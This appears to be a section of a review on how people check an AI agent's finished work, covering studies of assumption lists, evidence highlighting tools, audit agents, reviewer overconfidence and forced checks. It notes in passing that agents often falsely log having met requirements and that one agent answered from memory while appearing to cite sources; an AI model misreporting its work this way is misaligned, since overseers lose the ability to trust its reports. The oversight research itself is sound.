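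Readers might be just as lenient with an agent's report if it went out under a manager's name or with a note that a person had reviewed it. Tags wouldn't prevent this, because an inference tag is meant to make the reader examine the reasoning, and a reassuring byline makes that seem unnecessary. The stated author barely affected the three language models that rated the same comments, and on average the models rated the fallacies lower than people did. An overseer could therefore have a second model check the report for faulty inferences before a respected name on it influences readers.

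## Experiments on people checking an agent's finished work

Most people in the experiments on labelled text judged a short passage or a single answer. Someone overseeing an agent has to deal with the result, a log of many steps, and the pages or files the agent used. Several teams have given people this kind of material with errors in it and counted how many errors the participants found.

No published experiment appears to have tested the three-way tags on human overseers. Such a test would give some people an agent's report with evidence, inference and assumption tags, give others the same report without them, and compare how many errors each group catches. The idea has been proposed repeatedly. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), on language models that infer young people's mental health from social media conversations, recommends that these systems separate what they observed, what they inferred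 and what remains unestablished, and adds that such mechanisms still need evaluation. Sun and colleagues test whether software monitors can find assumptions that an agent never mentioned to its user, but not what people would do with the monitors' findings.

### An interface that listed the agent's assumptions

The closest test is in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, on an agent called Magentic-UI that operates a web browser.

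In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and two of the 12 participants noticed. An assumption tag should expose this kind of error, where the agent fills a gap and the only trace is a line in a long log.

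The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with citations, and a "specification". The specification had a checklist of requirements for the answer and a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would not want to bring guests.

| Summary | Wrong outputs caught | Average time on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
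| Paragraph with citations | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

The gap between 39% and 65% is a difference of only six judgments, 9 of 23 compared with 15 of 23. Each kind of summary also came with its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides the process.

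For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full interface and tested it on 12 new people. Everyone could see the agent's answer and its complete log with screenshots. The new version added a short summary, highlights on the relevant text and images, and the lists of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the person to the step in the log it came from.

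The interface approximated two of the three tags fairly well. Its highlights and links worked like evidence tags with pointers, and its list of assumptions worked like assumption tags, but it did not mark inferences.

Each participant judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four without, and had about five minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% without the new interface and 77.1% with it. The paper doesn't give separate detection and false alarm rates, but its average confidence scores fit only these whole-number counts:

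| | Without the new interface | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |

The detection rate was 54% in both conditions. The whole gain in accuracy came from people accepting two correct answers they would otherwise have rejected.

### What happened to confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7.

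| | Without the new interface | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 3.54 | 4.23 |

Without the new interface, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. An organization could therefore send low-confidence approvals to a second checker and expect to find many of the missed errors there. With the new interface the difference disappeared, so confidence would no longer have shown which approvals to recheck. The average confidence for missed errors comes from only 11 judgments in each condition, and the true increase with the new interface could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

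Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a row of green check marks made people overconfident. The researchers added the marks by hand but relied on the agent's account, so if the agent falsely logged that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark. Agents often make false claims of this kind about their work. One participant complained that the agent always seemed "100% confident".

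It is also possible that the list of assumptions helped people and the check marks misled them, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. The new interface changed too many things at once for anyone to tell. A better experiment would add only the list of assumptions.

Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions. One found it useful to know that the agent had chosen the most common of several dog breeds. Another accepted an answer partly because "the assumptions make sense to me as well", which is a poor reason when the most dangerous assumptions are the plausible ones. Two participants became suspicious when the list was short or empty, just as Grossman's buyers are suspicious of a seller who discloses nothing. Their reaction suggests that some overseers would notice if an agent listed too few assumptions.

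A list of assumptions can probably help more in ordinary work than this experiment suggests. Participants were checking answers to someone else's questions, so they often couldn't know whether an assumption was true or what the user would have wanted. The clinic's manager, by contrast, knows that the clinic started opening on Saturdays. Three participants said they would have made different assumptions for their own purposes, but the scoring allowed only one right answer. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would have narrowed any difference between the interfaces.

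### Better pointers to the evidence

An evidence label is useful only if its source lets a person check the claim, and a link to a web page often doesn't. Suppose an agent looks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit by choosing a location, applying a filter and sorting by price. A person who opens the link may get the site's default page, without those settings, and have to repeat the search to check the answer.

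*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that deals with this. A language model reads the agent's log and picks out the pages that the answer depended on. The tool then reopens each page live, with the agent's filters and search terms in place, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In the apartment example, the highlighted location is Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user can correct it there and see the right results.

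Fourteen people used the tool on four tasks and an ordinary interface with source links on four others. Both included the agent's step-by-step log. The agent was wrong on half the tasks, and participants had to submit the right answer, which is harder than spotting that something is wrong.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted, all tasks | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
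| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average time when people were right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The saving in time is clear, but the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (*p* = .29). Confidence again rose much more than accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own checks, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the steps they expected.

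The tool also changed how people worked. With source links, people who got the answer right often opened a browser and repeated the task without relying on the agent's account. With HANSEL, they nearly always began with the pages it had selected, and in half of these cases they never left the tool. This is efficient if the tool selects the right pages. On 96 tasks, the model found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. About 16% of the passages it highlighted were invalid, sometimes because it had treated its own reasoning as content from the page. An agent that made the same error while tagging its claims would label an inference as evidence.

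An incidental benefit of HANSEL is that users can see when evidence is missing. One agent, asked which wheelchair-accessible bar was closest to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from memory without visiting any relevant page. HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer, so the user would learn much the same thing as from an assumption tag, without relying on the agent to label it.

A larger experiment in *PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer improvement. It tested a browser extension that numbers the claims in an answer and highlights the support for each one on the page, which can be a sentence or part of an image, such as a building on a map. Each of 92 students judged eight answers, four with the highlights and references and four without. Some tasks involved finding facts on one long page, and others involved following an agent through several websites.

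With the highlights, students' overall accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, a difference too large to put down to chance. They caught 70% of the wrong answers, up from 60%, and their false alarm rate fell from 29% to 14%. Average time reportedly fell from 73 to 67 seconds, but the averages for the two kinds of task are all higher than that, so the exact saving is doubtful. Students were no faster at checking wrong answers.

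How much of this would carry over to tags depends on what the highlights were compared with. On the multi-step tasks, the version without highlights also left out the screenshots of what the agent had done, and students complained that they could see only the output and had to guess. This part of the experiment therefore compares having evidence with having very little, so an overseer who already has the agent's log would probably gain less from tags. On the single-page tasks, everyone could see the page, and accuracy rose from 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, to 62% with highlights.

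### What the three experiments have in common

The next table puts the results side by side. For HANSEL, "caught" means that the person also found the right answer.

| | Wrong outputs judged per condition | Caught without the aid | Caught with it | Correct outputs rejected without the aid | Correct outputs rejected with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and assumptions | 24 | 54% | 54% | 8% | 0% |
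| HANSEL | 28 | 61% | 68% | 11% | 4% |
| PageGuide | About 184 | 60% | 70% | 29% | 14% |

In every experiment, the aid cut false alarms by more than half, while the share of errors that people missed fell by a quarter at most. This makes sense. Following a pointer is a quick way to confirm a true claim, but when the claim is false, the pointer leads to whatever misled the agent, and the person still has to see what is wrong with it. Tags could therefore save an organization a good deal of unnecessary rework without making its overseers much better at catching errors. (The false alarms in the two smaller experiments number only six in total, so the pattern rests mainly on PageGuide.)

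### How large a proper test would have to be

People found 13 of 24 errors in both conditions, but listing assumptions may still have an effect. With so few judgments, the true change in the detection rate could plausibly be anything from a drop of 28 percentage points to a rise of 28.

A standard formula gives the number of wrong outputs that people must judge in each condition to tell two detection rates apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), it is

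*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. Suppose tags raise detection from 54% to 64%, which would be well worth having. Then *n* = 7.84 × (0.248 + 0.230) / 0.01, or about 375. The experiment on requirements and assumptions had 24, which gave it roughly a one in ten chance of detecting such an improvement. Halving the improvement to five points would raise the requirement to more than 1,500.

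PageGuide had about 184 wrong answers per condition. Its ten-point gain in detection is statistically borderline when considered separately from the fall in false alarms. If all the judgments were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

If each person judges two wrong outputs with tags and two without, getting 375 judgments per condition takes about 190 people. The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, which is far from true of judgments of the same task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that the share of people who fixed a hidden error ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another. A trial with only eight tasks might therefore mostly measure the peculiarities of those tasks, however many people took part. A good trial would need dozens of different errors, including some in claims that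 the agent had wrongly tagged as evidence.

### Reviewers with an AI assistant

Another way to help an overseer is to provide a second AI system that can answer questions about the first one's work. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight machine learning researchers in *DiscoveryAgent*. They took a paper that an AI system had written about its own research on proteins and inserted 36 errors that misrepresented the results. They left out errors that were obvious or impossible to find in the time available.

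Four of the researchers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the complete record of the research and an "audit agent" that could search everything and point to the relevant entries. Each person had an hour.

| | Paper and code | With the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reported problems that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

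The audit agent clearly helped, but the frequently quoted ratio of 14 to 1 is unreliable because the group without the agent found only one inserted error in total. That group was also barred from using any AI tools, a restriction few researchers would accept in real work. The comparison therefore shows the value of AI help in general, but provides little evidence about how the records or claims should be labelled. The problems that matched no inserted error may also be real, since a paper written by an AI system may well have had other faults.

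Even with the audit agent, people found under 10% of the inserted errors. An AI auditor did far better in a separate test by Queen and colleagues, who gave it 50 claims from a report, half of which they had falsified, along with the full research record. It scored 0.965 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if the auditor catches every false claim and flags no true ones. With the report alone, it scored 0.268. The record's organization also mattered. With another system's less orderly records, the auditor missed in all three attempts that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it.

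The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison of people with software. The software auditor received a numbered list of claims and had to give a verdict on each, while the human reviewers had a whole paper and had to decide where to look. This difference is relevant to tags because a tag rule also breaks a report into separate claims, which alone might help people. A trial of tags should therefore give the comparison group the same list of claims without the labels.

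### Why confidence is a poor guide

Dissanayake and colleagues examined how people miss errors in an agent's work while feeling sure of it. Their 36 participants each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed an automatic check on two, and passed the check but contained a hidden error on two. All participants had read beforehand that the check covered only basic functions and could miss errors.

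Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The passing check seems to have had much the same effect as the green check marks in the browser study, even though participants knew its limits.

How long people spent on a task was a better guide to whether they fixed its hidden error than how they felt. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors, and beginners fixed 17%. An organization could learn more about whether its overseers are really checking from which sources they open, and for how long, than from asking them.

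A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task that had failed its check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. If alertness does fade that fast, that is a reason to use tags, which repeat the warning with every claim. But people may stop paying attention to the "assumption" tag if the claims it marks nearly always turn out to be true.

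The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through, participants learned how well their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden errors before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice could account for some of the gain, since no group continued without feedback.

### Making people check before they accept

The papers on HANSEL and the assumptions interface both suggest cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt a person who is about to accept an AI system's output. *VArify* (2026) lists several kinds, including delaying the answer, asking for the user's own judgment first, and prompting the user to think about risks and alternatives.

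The evidence for cognitive forcing methods is mixed. According to the review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation reduces blind acceptance more reliably than explanations do, at least for one-off decisions. But three forcing methods failed in an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need such methods most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that in earlier work the stricter methods led to better decisions but were less pleasant to use. An overseer who has to approve dozens of reports a day would soon look for a way around them.

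Another weakness of forcing, which *VArify* points out for one kind of AI system, is that it makes people reflect without showing them where the fault is. Tags show overseers where to look but don't make them look, so the two could work well together. For example, the clinic's software might not accept the report until the manager had entered September's total bookings beside claim 4. Asking for the figure is better than asking the manager to tick a box marked "checked", because the manager could tick the box without checking anything. Entering the figure would also take little effort, which matters because, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier research, explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

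Nobody seems to have tested tags combined with forced checks. If the agent tagged a wrong assumption as evidence, the reviewer would not be forced to check it, so the software should also force a few spot checks on claims tagged as evidence.

The wording of the prompt might also matter. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people judged claims better when the AI presented its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation or no feedback. "Did the number of bookings change in September?" might therefore work better than "Assumption: the number of bookings was steady", which the manager could easily accept without checking.

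A more ambitious design would let the overseer change an assumption and see how the conclusions change. *AI Watchdog* reports that people became better at verifying and steering data analyses when the software split the work into steps and assumptions they could edit. Several participants in the browser study asked for such a feature. In the clinic report, the manager would replace "bookings were steady" with the real totals and the agent would redo the analysis. The new analysis would no longer support the case against the text messages, and the manager would not have to find the flaw in the original argument.
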